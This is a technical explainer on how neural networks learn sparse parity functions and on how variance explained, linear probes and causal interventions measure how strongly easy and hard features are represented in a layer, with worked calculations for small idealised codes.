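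Training can be followed exactly in an idealised network that divides the input into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums together. The gradient for the weight on a relevant bit is the product of the weights on the other k − 1 relevant bits, and the gradients for the weights on irrelevant bits are zero. With four relevant bits and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights grow together at a rate of w³, slowly at first and then very fast.

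With 64 input bits in four groups of 16, each sum contains one relevant bit with weight w and 15 noise bits with weight 1. The typical size of the total noise is about √15, or 3.9. The network makes no errors once w exceeds 15, because the noise can no longer change the sign of any sum. According to the growth equation, w passes 3.9 only after about 94% of the time it takes to reach 15, and the error is still close to 40% at that point. Barak and colleagues prove that, for three or more relevant bits, the share of training time spent at 49% error or worse approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

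The proof for ordinary ReLU networks is more limited. It requires starting weights of +1 and −1, an even number of relevant bits, and a batch of about n^k examples, which is large enough for the relevant bits to emerge after a single update. In the experiments, training succeeded even with one example per update, and the paper leaves the reason as an open problem.

### Inputs and targets that reveal the bits

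Finding the relevant bits is much easier if each one correlates with the label on its own. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, studied an input distribution where this holds for parities of an odd number of bits. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, and the other bits vary independently.

In the second half of the distribution, the relevant bits are all equal, so the product of an odd number of them has the same value as each one. Across the whole distribution, each relevant bit therefore agrees with the label on 75% of examples, while each noise bit agrees on 50%. With an even number of relevant bits, the product would always be +1 in the second half, and each relevant bit would also agree with the label on 50% of examples. Daniely and Malach prove that the first gradient step gives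 some of the units large, nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and small weights on the noise bits. Those units then respond to the number of relevant bits that are +1, and the remaining steps only have to find output weights that compute the parity from that number.

The uniform half of the inputs still requires the full parity. Daniely and Malach show that a linear readout from any fixed set of features does badly on some of these parities unless the number of features or the size of the readout weights is exponential in k. In a less artificial test, they tested whether models could tell if the sum of handwritten digits was odd or even. With one digit, linear methods did nearly as well as a ReLU network with 512 hidden units. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy and the linear methods barely beat chance.

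Training can also find the relevant bits through simpler terms in the target function's expansion. Abbe and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 and 2022 as the "staircase property". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, describes the property as necessary and nearly sufficient for gradient training to learn a sparse function in a two-layer network. Parity lacks it because parity can't be built up from lower-order correlations.

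W XOR (X AND Y) is a function that does have it. In ±1 form, XOR is multiplication, so multiplying the expansion of AND by W gives:

½W + ½WX + ½WY − ½WXY

Because of the first term, W alone agrees with the answer on three quarters of inputs. For the 31-bit unit with equal weights, the gradient for W is 0.32, compared with 0.035 for X and Y. As the weight on W grows, the unit's on/off pattern comes to depend mainly on W. The term ½WX then gives X a gradient of up to 0.25, and ½WY does the same for Y. Training therefore finds W first and uses it to find X and Y. The parity W XOR X XOR Y has only the term WXY, so training can't find one bit first and use it to find the others.

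In later work (2023), Abbe and colleagues define the "leap" of a function as the largest number of new bits that training has to find at once. The leap is 1 for W XOR (X AND Y) and 4 for the parity of four bits. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy bit A isn't one of the four parity bits, so learning A doesn't reduce the leap.

### Sudden generalisation

A network trained on a fixed set of examples can lower its loss by memorising them, which it can't do when every update uses fresh examples. It gets every training example right early on, but its accuracy on new examples plateaus at chance and jumps to nearly 100% much later. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

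Merrill and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on the parity of three bits out of 40. They used 1,000 training examples and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. To find the units that mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights and looked for the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the full network. This set shrank by orders of magnitude at the same time as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, it ended up with six units three times and eight units twice.

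For most of training, the weights of the units in this final set were about the same size on average as those of the other units. Shortly before the jump, they started to grow quickly while the other units' weights decayed. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork, which fits the training examples but generalises badly, and a sparse one that computes the parity. They think the weight growth probably causes the change in predictions, but their evidence is mainly that the two happen together. The sparse subnetworks' final sizes match those of the six-unit and eight-unit networks in the previous section, which suggests that training finds something similar.

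Changing the gradient step can shorten the delay. A layer's gradient is a matrix that can be split into perpendicular directions of different strengths. Ordinary training moves quickly along the strong directions and slowly along the weak ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) keeps the directions but makes all the strengths equal.

The theoretical analysis covers a linear classifier with two input features, one of which has a very small variance, ε. From large starting weights, ordinary gradient descent takes about 1/ε steps to generalise, whereas the time for the modified version doesn't depend on ε. In experiments on sparse parity, the modified version also generalised much earlier than ordinary gradient descent. A linear classifier can't compute parity, so the theory offers only an analogy for why the modified version works on sparse parity.

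### Transformers and MLPs

A transformer updates each position in its input sequence using a weighted average of other positions. It computes those weights, called attention, from the input. In Paren's experiments, MLPs learned more efficiently than transformers, although Paren cites a theoretical result that a single attention head can find a few relevant bits efficiently while an MLP with a similar number of parameters can't.

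Paren trained three-layer MLPs and three-block transformers on the parity of half of d input bits, so d = 16 means eight relevant bits. Under the fixed training budget, each network got up to 10,000 updates with 256 examples per update.

With 8,000 training examples, the MLP reliably learned parities up to d = 16. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, so it generalised from about an eighth of them. With ten times as much data, the limit rose to d = 22. The number of possible sets of relevant bits is 12,870 at d = 16 and 705,432 at d = 22, which is slightly more than the number of ways to choose four bits from 64.

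The transformer also reached d = 16 with 8,000 examples, but larger training sets made it worse. When trained on an endless supply of fresh examples, it learned the parity perfectly for d = 8, reached 78.5% accuracy for d = 10 and stayed at chance for d = 12 and above.

This is partly because a fixed number of updates gives fewer passes over a larger dataset. Paren therefore also used a scaled budget, in which the number of updates grew with the dataset so that the network would see each example about 320 times. The transformer's accuracy on training and test data was as follows.

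| Training examples | d = 18, fixed budget (train / test) | d = 18, scaled budget (train / test) | d = 22, scaled budget (train / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% | 83.1% / 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% | 82.2% / 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% | 90.4% / 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% | 87.6% / 60.0% |
| 240,000 | not run | 100% / 100% | 77.1% / 70.2% |

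Under the fixed budget, the transformer memorised the smallest dataset without generalising and couldn't fit the largest. Under the scaled budget, more data helped, and the longest parity it learned rose from d = 14 with 2,400 examples to d = 20 with 240,000. But at d = 22 it fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, despite ten times as many updates. Its test accuracy was still higher with the larger dataset, so the problem is training speed, and the extra data doesn't harm what the network eventually learns. The two budgets are identical at 8,000 examples, so the difference between 75.7% and 70.5% in that row roughly shows how much results vary between sets of runs.

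Paren suggests that more varied data makes the useful part of each gradient smaller relative to the noise, but doesn't test this. Because of the slowdown, training may be faster if it starts with less data. With 80,000 examples and the fixed budget, the best of three schedules used a tenth of the data for the first 90% of training, then all of it.

The two networks differed in more than their architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, a lower learning rate and extra regularisation. Paren didn't match them on parameters or computation, and chose sizes at which both would learn some parities and fail on others in the same range. The comparison is therefore between two particular set-ups. The difference in parameters favours the transformer, though. In a further test with fresh data, an MLP with only about 2,000 parameters learned parities up to d = 18, while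 a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with d = 8.

Transformers did better when the data was noisy. When the parity matched the label on only some of the training examples, Paren's MLPs tended to memorise the exceptions and lost more accuracy than the transformers. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage over LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They flipped input bits at random during training, kept the labels from the original inputs, and tested the networks on clean inputs. Transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on the parity of four bits out of 20 without noise, but only transformers could still learn it with noise.

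Peters and colleagues connect this to the tendency of transformers to learn functions with low sensitivity. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, but minimising the error on noisy data still leads to it. If each bit flips with probability 0.1, the parity of four noisy bits matches the true label about 70% of the time, and no other rule does better.

For many other functions, the best rule for noisy data is simpler than the original function. Take the AND of four bits, and suppose noise flips each bit with probability 0.2. Even when all four noisy bits are 1, the chance that all four original bits were 1 is only 41%, so the best prediction is always "no". Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the original function.

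To separate the effects of simplicity and accuracy, Peters and colleagues then chose a function for which a much less sensitive rule was almost as accurate on the noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. They could learn the original function when the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, but only if the term's weight was within a narrow range. On this evidence, a transformer's success with noisy parity does not reliably predict how well it will learn other functions.

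### Learning parity in smaller steps

All of these networks had to produce the parity in one step. If a network can write down intermediate results and gets feedback on them, it can build a long parity from two-bit ones, like the circuit of XORs in the previous section. Each step then involves far fewer candidates, because 64 bits contain only 2,016 pairs but 635,376 sets of four.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity this way, assuming the number of relevant bits is a power of two. The transformer multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, adds the products to its sequence, and repeats this with the products until only one is left. The paper also analyses a version that updates a running parity one relevant bit at a time.

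How quickly the network learns the steps depends on the feedback. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own steps and receives a reward for good ones. If each step is rewarded for being correct given the network's previous step, even when that previous step was wrong, the network learns the whole chain in one gradient update. The same happens in supervised training when the network receives the correct earlier steps as input. If it has to continue from its own earlier steps but match a fixed correct answer, feedback on a later step is useful only once the earlier ones are right, so the network learns one step per update.

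The proofs rely on design choices that make the task much easier. Lyu and colleagues fix in advance which earlier results each step can attend to and choose an activation function that suits two-bit parity, so the network only has to find the right pair at each step. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the gradient again contains almost no information about which bits are relevant.

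## How is the strength of a feature in a representation measured?

Lampinen and colleagues use variance explained to compare how strongly the penultimate layer reflects the bit A and the four-bit parity. Variance explained is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a linear regression can predict from a feature's value alone. For small layers, we can calculate it by hand. Parity often explains little of the variance, even in a layer that computes only parity.

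### Predicting activations from a feature

The measure needs two sets of inputs that the network didn't train on. On one set, the regression finds the constant and slope for each unit that best predict its activation from the feature's value. On the other, it uses these to predict every unit's activation on every input. The score is then

R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the representation of an input, ĥ is the regression's prediction of it, and h̄ is the average representation. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared errors over all units. The denominator is the layer's total variance.

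A Boolean feature has only two values, so the regression predicts the average representation when the feature is 0 and the average when it is 1. For a balanced feature, ignoring sampling error, R² is a quarter of the squared distance between these two averages, divided by the total variance. If one feature explains a tenth as much variance as another, its averages are about a third as far apart.

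Take the counting code for XOR, with two ReLU units and bits in 0/1 form.

| x | y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/2. The second has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16, so the total variance is 11/16. The average representation is (1, 0) when XOR is 1 and (1, ½) when XOR is 0. These points are ½ apart, and the variance XOR explains is a quarter of the squared distance between them, or 1/16. XOR therefore explains 1/11 of the total variance, about 9%, even though the layer's only purpose is to compute it.

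The formula printed in Lampinen and colleagues' paper instead divides the squared error on each input by the squared length of that input's representation, then averages the ratios. For the input 00 in the table above, this would mean dividing by zero. They describe the measure in words as the R² of a linear regression, so they probably meant the standard formula. Another variant computes R² separately for each unit and averages the results. For this code, the two units have R² values of 0 and 1/3, which gives 1/6 instead of 1/11. Percentages from different papers therefore aren't always comparable.

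### Negative scores and learning curves

R², the share of variance explained, can be negative on inputs that weren't used to fit the regression. In an everyday regression it can't be, as the research-methods blog Data Colada notes. There, R² is computed on the same data used for the fit, and on those data a fitted line can always do at least as well as predicting the average. Suppose a unit is 0 or 1 at random, regardless of parity. By chance, its average on the inputs used for fitting might be 0.52 when parity is odd and 0.48 when it is even. If both averages are 0.5 on a second set of inputs, these predictions do slightly worse there than a constant 0.5, and R² is −0.0016. Lampinen and colleagues report some negative values in a transformer where none of the features explained much variance.

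A regression with more predictors can fit more noise. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025) point out in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram* that adding a predictor can lower the variance explained on held-out data. With 1,000 inputs for fitting and a unit unrelated to the predictors, the expected score is about −0.2% for a single Boolean feature and −1.6% for sixteen separate patterns. A small negative score therefore means that nothing in the fit carried over to new inputs.

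For their learning curves, Lampinen and colleagues usually divide the variance a feature accounts for by the layer's total variance at the end of training, rather than its total variance at the time. Suppose the layer's total variance grows from 2 early in training to 10 at the end, while the variance the feature accounts for grows from 0.8 to 5. The feature's share of the current variance rises only from 40% to 50%, but the plotted curve rises from 8% to 50%. Much of a steep rise can therefore come from overall growth in the activations.

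### Why the features should be independent

In the XOR example, x and y each explain 5/11 of the variance, and XOR explains the remaining 1/11. These shares can be added because the three features are uncorrelated with one another, including XOR with its own two bits. Xiang and colleagues show that when predictors are correlated, two of them together can explain more or less than the sum of their separate shares.

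When features together explain less variance than the sum of their individual shares, those shares count some of the variance more than once. Imagine a layer with one unit for A and one for the parity, each with the same variance. A explains half of the total. If we treated the four input copies of A as four features, each would also explain half, and their shares would add up to 200%.

Two predictors can also explain more variance together than the sum of what each explains alone. Suppose a unit copies A, and the two predictors are A + B and B, where B is a bit independent of A. The sum A + B explains half of the unit's variance, and B alone explains none. Together they explain all of the variance, because subtracting B from A + B leaves A.

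When features are correlated, a measure can also assign importance to features that the network doesn't use. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial images where the properties that influenced each network's activations were known. As the correlation between some irrelevant properties and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that plain R² assigned to the irrelevant properties grew by a factor of 8 to 16. The factor was at most 1.2 with the paper's own method, which first separates the overlapping properties and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor.

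Lampinen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by generating A and the parity independently. Only small chance correlations remain in a finite sample, so little of the variance credited to A is due to the parity.

### Probes run the regression backwards

A linear probe predicts the feature from the activations. In the XOR example, the first unit minus twice the second equals XOR on every input, so a probe would be 100% accurate. Yet XOR explains only 1/11 of the variance in the activations. A probe requires only one weighted sum that separates the two answers, and its weights can cancel everything else. The regression from XOR to the activations is measured on all the variation in the units, most of which follows x + y.

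A probe can recover a feature perfectly even when the feature explains an arbitrarily small share of the variance. Suppose one unit carries 10A and another carries the parity as 0 or 1, so their variances are 25 and 1/4. The parity explains only 1/101 of the total variance, but a threshold on the second unit recovers it without error. Scaling up the first unit pushes this share towards zero, while the probe's accuracy stays at 100%.

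If a network always computes parity correctly, parity must explain a nonzero share of the variance in its penultimate layer. A weighted sum of that layer's activations is always above a threshold for odd inputs and below it for even ones, so the sum's average differs between the two groups. The average representations must then differ too.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% accuracy, each at its best layer. They then predicted the network's activations from several sets of features and measured how much the error grew when they removed one set. Removing the speech sounds increased the error more than removing the speaker's identity, although speaker identity was easier to decode. In a version of the network trained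 further to recognise speakers, probes could still read speech sounds from the top layers, but these features explained a negligible share of the variance there.

A probe can reach high accuracy on a layer that has learned nothing. Lampinen and colleagues could decode A from an untrained network, and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) proves more generally that a weighted sum of enough random units can recover any property of the input that is smooth enough in a certain mathematical sense. The number of units needed grows with the property's complexity.

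A probe fitted without a penalty on its weights may also decode a feature well while pointing in a direction that has little effect on the network's output. When the directions in a layer are uncorrelated, least squares sets each direction's weight to its covariance with the feature divided by its variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that sampling noise gives even an unused direction a small covariance with the feature. Dividing that covariance by a tiny variance can give the unused direction a large weight in the probe.

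### Whether the network uses what the regression finds

Regression in either direction cannot show whether a network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Measuring variance also cannot replace a test of whether the network uses the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on a language model in which a component with less of the variance had a larger effect on the task.

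Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a causal test on one of their trained MLPs. For each feature, they took the difference between the regression's two predicted representations and added or subtracted multiples of it in the penultimate layer. Moving along A's direction flipped the network's answer about A on every test input without changing its answers about parity. Moving along the parity direction flipped the answers about parity without changing those about A, except when the change was very large, which also disturbed the answers about A.

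Smaller changes were enough to flip the parity answers. This fits with parity's low variance, since its two average representations are closer together and the readout has to respond to a smaller difference. At least in this case, the network uses the low-variance parity signal.

### A separate indicator for every pattern

Much of a layer's activity can reflect intermediate steps in computing parity that parity's own value doesn't predict. In the XOR example, the count x + y is one such step, because its average is the same for both values of XOR. To include these steps, Lampinen and colleagues also measure the variance explained by all the input patterns relevant to the hard feature.

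The four bits W, X, Y and Z can form sixteen patterns, from 0000 to 1111. Each pattern gets an indicator variable, which is 1 when the input has that pattern and 0 otherwise. The regression predicts each unit's activation from these indicators, which amounts to predicting the unit's average activation for each pattern. The scoring formula stays the same.

These indicators make every function of the four bits linear. If g is such a function, then

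g = g(0000) · I₀₀₀₀ + g(0001) · I₀₀₀₁ + … + g(1111) · I₁₁₁₁

where each I is the indicator for its pattern. On any input, all the terms but one vanish, and the remaining term is the right value. The same regression can therefore predict a count, a detector, an XOR of two of the bits or any other intermediate step, without our having to know which method the network uses. Any unit that depends only on these four bits gets a score of 100%.

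A separate indicator for each value of each bit wouldn't be enough, because a weighted sum of these indicators can't represent a combination such as "W but not X". *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) uses an additive regression of this kind on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The regression has an indicator for every value of 63 variables, and it leaves anything that depends on a combination of variables unexplained. In our XOR layer, separate indicators for x and y would explain 10/11 of the variance and miss the 1/11 due to XOR.

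A needs no such extension because it has one relevant bit and two patterns, so its pattern regression is identical to the ordinary one. But the comparison between A and the parity is now uneven in another way, because the parity has sixteen indicators and A has two. Shen and colleagues warn that the contribution of a set of features depends on how many dimensions the set has and how rich it is. A high pattern score for the parity bits shows only that the layer varies with those bits in some way, not necessarily with their parity.

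### The calculation for four bits

The four-unit counting code from earlier has activations ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1), ReLU(s − 2) and ReLU(s − 3), where s is the number of ones. Of the sixteen patterns, one has s = 0, four have s = 1, six have s = 2, four have s = 3 and one has s = 4. This gives the following averages and variances.

| Unit | Average, odd patterns | Average, even patterns | Variance |
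|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s) | 2 | 2 | 256/256 |
| ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 9/8 | 207/256 |
| ReLU(s − 2) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 92/256 |
| ReLU(s − 3) | 0 | 1/8 | 15/256 |

The differences between the odd and even averages are 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8. Their squares add up to 6/64, and a quarter of that, 6/256, is the variance that parity explains. The total variance is 570/256, so parity explains 6/570 of it, or about 1%.

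The rest of the variance comes from the intermediate steps. Each of the four bits explains 130/570 of the total variance, so together they account for 91%. The parities of pairs and triples of bits account for nearly 8%. The layer computes parity exactly, but its activity varies mostly with the individual bits, because the count increases with each of them.

In the sixteen-detector code, each unit is 1 on one pattern and 0 on the other fifteen. Its variance is 1/16 − 1/256 = 15/256, so the total variance of the sixteen units is 240/256. Each odd detector averages 1/8 over the eight odd patterns and 0 over the eight even ones, and the reverse holds for each even detector. The squared distance between the average odd and even representations is therefore 16 × 1/64 = 1/4. The variance explained by parity is a quarter of this, or 16/256, which is 1/15 of the total.

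The same steps work for any number of bits, k. With one detector for each pattern, the total variance is 1 − 1/2^k and the part due to parity is 1/2^k, so parity's share is 1/(2^k − 1). Leaving out the detectors for even-parity patterns halves both quantities and doesn't change the share, so two one-sided detectors for XOR, "x but not y" and "y but not x", give 1/3. With ten bits, parity would explain less than 0.1% of the variance.

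| Layer | The feature itself | Each relevant bit | All relevant patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, counting | 1/11 | 5/11 | 1 |
| XOR, one-sided detectors | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Four-bit parity, counting | 1/95 | 13/57 | 1 |
| Four-bit parity, sixteen detectors | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1 |

The detector codes spread the variance equally over the parities of all fifteen non-empty subsets of the four bits, so the full parity gets as much variance as each individual bit. The counting code strongly favours the individual bits.

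The two measures can also rank features in opposite orders. Suppose we extend the four-unit counting code with a unit that copies A. A then explains 10% of the variance, which is more than the 0.9% that the parity explains on the narrower measure but less than the 90% that the patterns of the parity bits explain on the broader one.

All of these layers are idealised, and the fractions aren't predictions for a trained deep network. The fractions also depend on the scale of each unit. In the counting code for XOR, doubling the second unit's activation and halving its output weight to compensate raises XOR's share from 1/11 to 1/5. A trained layer also carries some noise bits and may mix several codes. If the earlier layers of a deep network passed on only the parity, parity would explain 100% of the penultimate layer's variance.

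### What both measures can miss

The pattern regression can fit only functions of the relevant bits, so it can miss some or all of the variance of a unit that also depends on an irrelevant bit N. The patterns explain one third of the variance of a unit that computes W AND N, because the unit's average is ½ when W is 1 and 0 when W is 0. They explain none of the variance of a unit that computes W XOR N, because its average is ½ for both values of W.

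A layer could contain everything needed to compute parity in this hidden form. In ±1 notation, suppose four units have activations WN, XN, YN and ZN. Their product is WXYZ, because N appears four times and cancels out, so a later layer could recover the parity exactly. But each unit averages zero on every pattern of W, X, Y and Z, so both measures are zero. This can happen only before the penultimate layer, because a linear readout couldn't get the parity from these units.

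*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS: The Velocity Ring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case in a network built as a puzzle. The network predicts eight yes-or-no features of a text, and its second hidden layer stores one of them, "country", as an XOR with another, "food". At that layer, a linear probe for country got 43% accuracy, while a nonlinear probe got 96%. Texts with and without the country feature had the same average representation, so a regression from country alone would explain almost none of the variation in the representation. A regression from indicators for the four combinations of country and food could reveal the difference, but only if someone knew to pair those two features.

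Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their linear analysis would miss a hard feature entangled with noise inputs. They argue the analysis is still informative because the features they regress on account for most of the total variance in their networks and the causal test works. Their 2025 paper gives homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted, as an extreme example of how much activity can differ from the computation it carries out.

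The pattern regression can also produce a positive score when the network has computed nothing, because an untrained layer's activity already varies with W, X, Y and Z, as it does with the other input bits. Lampinen and colleagues found that before training, the patterns of the parity bits explained more of the penultimate layer's variance than A did. A high pattern score is therefore an upper limit on the layer's linear response to those four bits, and may include activity that doesn't contribute to the parity output.

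## How much more strongly are easy features represented than parity, and why?

In the penultimate layer of the trained network, the easy bit A explains over 50% of the variance and the four-bit parity explains around 5%. Lampinen and colleagues report these figures in their 2025 paper, for an experiment they first published in 2024. Incomplete learning of the parity doesn't explain the gap, because the network's loss on both outputs falls towards zero.

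### The size of the gap

Lampinen and colleagues trained this network ten times from different random starting weights, using plain gradient descent, and averaged the results. A and the four parity bits had separate input positions, so neither output could be computed from the other's inputs.

This tenfold gap in variance means that the average representations for the two values of A are about three times as far apart as those for odd and even parity.

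Neither feature's value explains the remaining 45% or so of the variance. Some of it presumably comes from intermediate steps towards the parity, and some from noise bits. A is independent of the parity bits W, X, Y and Z, so their shares of the variance add up, and everything that depends on those four bits can account for at most half of the total. The parity itself must then make up at least a tenth of that part, compared with only 1% (counting) or 7% (sixteen detectors) in the idealised one-layer codes from the previous section. The comparison is rough because these fractions depend on how each unit is scaled, but it suggests that the earlier layers have already merged some of the intermediate values.

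### How the gap develops during training

A's share of the variance rises early in training, as the network learns to output A. It starts rising again much later, when accuracy on the parity begins to improve, and climbs well past the level at which the network was already getting A right every time. This second rise is steepest while accuracy on the parity is improving fastest. The parity gains some variance too, but A gains much more, so learning the parity widens the gap between them.

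The curves are divided by the layer's final variance, which is fixed, so the second rise means that the two average representations for A moved farther apart. When Lampinen and colleagues divided by the layer's current total variance instead, A was still represented much more strongly.

They describe the effect as a cooperative pressure between the two features but don't establish what causes it. The loss function probably contributes, since cross-entropy keeps pushing the two values of A further apart even when every answer is right. But this alone would produce slow, steady growth, and wouldn't explain why the growth speeds up when the network learns the parity.

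Shared units might explain the timing. In the one run that Lampinen and colleagues examined unit by unit, the units that ended up with the most information about parity were those that had carried the most about A. Suppose one of these units has the activation 2A + 0.2P, where A and the parity P are both ±1. The variance due to A is 4 and the variance due to P is 0.04. If training doubles the unit's incoming weights to strengthen its parity signal, these become 16 and 0.16, so A gains a hundred times as much variance as P. This mechanism is a guess, and testing it would require tracking how the weights into those units change.

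### Does the network use these signals?

A regression could attribute activity to a feature even if that activity doesn't affect the readout. This is unlikely to be true of all the activity attributed to either feature, because in the previous section's intervention test, moderately shifting the representation along a feature's difference vector (the difference between its two average representations) flipped only the answers about that feature.

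The parity answers flipped after a smaller push, which fits with the parity vector being about a third as long as A's. If the network is about equally confident in both answers, a step along the parity vector changes the parity output about three times as much as an equal step along A's vector changes A's output. Random disturbances in the layer could then flip parity answers more easily. Lampinen and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't measure it.

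They ran the test on a single trained network. They also note that in tests of this kind, a strong push can overwhelm another mechanism that normally contributes to the same answer, making the pushed direction look like the only one that matters.

The test also can't show that the network needs all of A's variance. The two outputs depend on only two directions in a 64-dimensional layer, and the rest of the activity doesn't affect the answers. A's difference vector could combine a part that affects A's output with a part that affects neither output. Pushing along the whole vector would still flip the answer, so much of A's 50% could be surplus.

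### Learning order

The network learns A long before the parity, so A's larger share of the variance might simply result from that order. To check, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one output until it converged and only then added the other. Training on A first made little difference, because the network learns A first anyway. Training on the parity first narrowed the gap, but A still explained more variance at the end. The parity explained more while it was the only trained output, but A overtook it soon after being added.

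The late growth seems to depend on which feature the network learns first. When it learned the parity first, the variance explained by all patterns of the parity's four bits grew again later in training, much as A's does in the standard runs. Learning the second feature may increase the variance explained by the first.

A keeps some of its head start even when the network is trained on the parity first. A can be read even from an untrained network, so the layer probably still carries it throughout the parity stage. When training on A begins, the network only has to amplify that signal, whereas it had no parity signal to amplify when training on the parity began.

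Lampinen and colleagues also varied how often features occurred. They trained networks on two single-bit features and two parities, with one feature of each kind true in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. Over 32 runs, the rarer feature of each kind tended to explain less variance, although the networks got all four outputs right. They suggest that common features effectively receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier.

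Part of this difference follows from the definition of variance, regardless of learning order. If a feature is true for a share p of the inputs and the average representations of its two values are a distance d apart, the feature explains p(1 − p)d² of the variance. This is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain 64% less variance even if the network separated its two values by the same distance. Because the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of learning order, the prevalence result is weaker evidence for the learning-order explanation than it first appears.

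### Many ways to compute the same feature

The other proposed cause is that a network can compute parity using several codes that can't be converted into one another, whereas all the natural codes for A are equivalent. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that a wide layer tends to mix these parity codes. The activity behind the parity output is then spread over many dimensions that vary in different ways, and only a little of it varies with parity.

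If this were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear once the regression can predict every intermediate step. Lampinen and colleagues tested this using the regression with a separate indicator for each pattern of the relevant bits. They applied it to hard features ranging from ANDs of several bits to more complex functions, with the following results.

| Training | Using the hard feature's value alone | Using all patterns of its bits |
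|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Large gap in favour of A | Gap still quite large |
| Hard feature first | Smaller gap, A still ahead | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

Only the two changes together remove the gap. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from both later learning and the larger number of ways to represent a hard feature.

Of the two changes, training on the hard feature first changes the network, while counting all patterns changes only the measurement. Apart from sampling error, the broader measurement can only raise the hard feature's score and leaves A's score the same, so some narrowing of the gap was guaranteed.

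The gap stays large when the network learns both features together, and this result is more informative. Before training, the patterns of the parity bits explain more variance than A does. This is because A's four copies give it roughly the same total weight in the random layers as the four parity bits have together, and the patterns also capture any interactions between those bits. By the end of simultaneous training, A explains far more variance than the full set of patterns. Training therefore amplified A much more than all the activity that depends on the parity bits, including every intermediate step, so the many codes can't be the only cause of the gap.

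The case where the gap vanishes is harder to interpret, because the pattern score also includes activity that doesn't help compute the parity. Training on the parity first may amplify useful intermediate steps, leftover copies of the bits, or both. Running the same regression on four noise bits would give a baseline for activity the network doesn't need.

The experiments also don't vary the number of codes independently of difficulty. The parity differs from A in its number of codes, its sensitivity, the size of its early gradients and the number of layers it needs. A cleaner test would compare two features that networks learn equally fast but can represent in different numbers of ways. Lampinen and colleagues are cautious on this point, putting "explain" in quotation marks when they describe removing the gap and attributing most of it to the two causes in their 2025 paper.

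*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) offers indirect evidence about the number of codes. Small networks with two input bits learned between one and six logic gates at once, with one output for each gate. The researchers counted how many different interpretations of each network's computation fitted its activity. The count fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and further gates made no statistically significant difference. If extra tasks also limit which codes a network can learn, the many-codes effect might be weaker in networks that do many things at once. But the study counted interpretations of trained networks, not the codes that training could have produced.

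### Four features at once

Networks used in practice compute far more than two features. As a small step toward that, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on 128 datasets, each with four features drawn at random from five types that ranged from single bits to four-bit parity. Adding single-bit features lowered the share of variance that the other features explained. Adding hard features raised the share explained by simpler ones. Adding features of intermediate difficulty, such as XOR, raised the share explained by simpler features and lowered the share explained by equally or more complex ones.

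Simple arithmetic could explain some of this pattern. If every single-bit feature contributed a variance of 10 and every parity a variance of 1, whatever else the network learned, their shares of the total variance would still depend on the mix of features.

| Features learned | Total variance | Share of each single bit | Share of each parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single bits, one parity | 31 | 32% | 3% |
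| One single bit, three parities | 13 | 77% | 8% |

A single bit's share more than doubles when parities replace the other single bits, even though its own representation has not changed. The rise in simple features' share is therefore weak evidence that hard features amplify them. The two-feature learning curves are better evidence because they show the variance due to A growing on a fixed scale.

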